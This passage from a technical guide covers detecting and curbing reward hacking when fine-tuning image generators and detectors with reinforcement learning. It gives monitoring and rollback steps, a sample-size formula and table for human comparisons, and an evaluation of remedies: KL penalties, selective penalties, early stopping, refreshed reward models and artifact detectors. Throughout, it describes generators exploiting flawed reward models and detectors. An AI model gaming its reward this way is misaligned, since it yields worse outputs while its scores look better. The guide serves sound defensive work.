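5. Test task accuracy for regressions. For a detector, this means mAP on new images with boxes that people drew, broken down by object size. Scoring the output again after deleting duplicates shows how much they matter. For a generator, counting, positions and lettering need separate tests, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

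6. Collect new judgments on the current model's outputs. People compare a few hundred fresh pairs, and the developer measures how often the reward model agrees with them. If agreement has fallen close to 50%, a higher reward no longer indicates a better picture. The same test works for an automatic check, as Kamath and colleagues showed with GenEval.

7. Stop or roll back. The developer should save a checkpoint at every inspection and return to the last one before the held-out scores fell. Waiting for obvious damage is risky, since Ba and colleagues report that a run is hard to recover once exploitation is well under way. When their own system drops a harmful reward, it also resumes from an earlier checkpoint. Resuming with the same reward would probably lead back to the same flaw.

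### How many comparisons are enough

The number of comparisons depends on how small an improvement the developer wants to detect. To distinguish a true win rate $p$ from 50%, the usual approximation is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05, so $n$ is about 780. The hours below assume 9.4 seconds per comparison.

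| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 12.8 |
| 55% | 780 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 190 | 0.5 |
| 65% | 85 | 0.2 |

With 400 comparisons, a developer would fail to detect a true 55% win rate about half the time. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons, so confirming gains of one or two points is rarely worthwhile for a small team.

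These figures assume that votes are independent, but votes on the same pair are not. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, who trained generators on synthetic scenes, two annotators agreed on a pair 83.8% of the time. At that level of agreement and a win rate near 50%, three votes on one pair carry about as much information as 1.3 independent votes. A team can therefore estimate the win rate more precisely by collecting votes on new prompts than by collecting more votes on the same pairs. Repeated votes still help measure how much people disagree.

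The same study gives an example of a realistic margin. Adding synthetic scenes to GenEval2 produced a 58.6% win rate on 160 prompts, with an interval from 52.6% to 64.6%. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but the improvement could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

Testing many checkpoints also increases the risk of at least one false positive, which can reach 23% for five checkpoints that are no better than the original. It is safer to choose a checkpoint by its held-out scores and then run one human test on prompts that were not used to choose it.

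### Which remedies work

Evidence is mixed on whether penalizing a model for moving away from its starting version reduces exploitation. Liang and colleagues found that the penalty mainly slows training. Runs with and without it showed similar exploitation when they reached similar rewards. Yang and colleagues also used the penalty, and both of their runs still went wrong.

He et al. got better results by penalizing selectively. For each picture, their method takes the share of the batch that the picture outscores on the trained reward and subtracts the average share it outscores on two other scorers. If a picture with readable text outscores 95% of the batch on the text score but only 20% and 30% on the other two, the gap is 0.70 and the text score is suspect. The method penalizes only the roughly 10% of pictures with the largest gaps. It also updates the reference model during training,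 so the penalty doesn't keep pulling the generator back to where it started, and gives more weight to good pictures that differ from the others in their group.

| Training on GenEval, per He and colleagues | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
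| Penalty on suspect pictures | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| The same, with extra weight for variety | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty protected image quality, but the model trained with it reached a lower GenEval score in the same 2,000 steps, so stopping the unpenalized run earlier might have given a similar result. The selective versions are more convincing because they reached 0.95 on GenEval with much less damage, but their HPSv3 and PickScore results stayed below the starting model's. The method also depends on scorers that don't share the trained reward's flaws. It uses the aesthetic score, which was higher for the distorted picture in 118 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs, so it may not catch distorted limbs.

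Early stopping needs no new model and works with any reward. It would have avoided the visible damage in both of Yang and colleagues' runs if someone had been watching the outside judges' grades. But it gives up whatever the model could still have learned, and it doesn't help when a reward starts causing harm almost at once. Liang and colleagues still recommend it as a safeguard when training on several rewards.

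Refreshing the reward model with new human judgments addresses the cause more directly, because the new examples include the flaws that have just appeared in training. There is less evidence here for this remedy than for the others. Kamath and colleagues show that an old judge becomes inaccurate on new generators, but don't train a generator with a refreshed one. Mao and colleagues retrained their reward model during a run, but without new human votes.

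Targeted detectors have the best evidence for fixing a known fault with little or no new labeling. ArtifactReward needed only about 200 labeled pictures, and the penalty in *VLM-R1* stopped redundant boxes with no new labels. How to include the detector in the reward is less clear. Hong and colleagues added theirs to the other rewards and realism improved, whereas Ban and colleagues got much better results when their detectors for garbled lettering and unwanted photographic style acted only as a veto. One possible reason is that distorted limbs are a fault in most pictures, while lettering and photographic style are faults only for some prompts. With either method, a detector covers only the faults its developers have already noticed, and the generator may learn to exploit the detector's errors too. The detector's accuracy therefore needs to be checked on fresh outputs, as the other rewards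 do.
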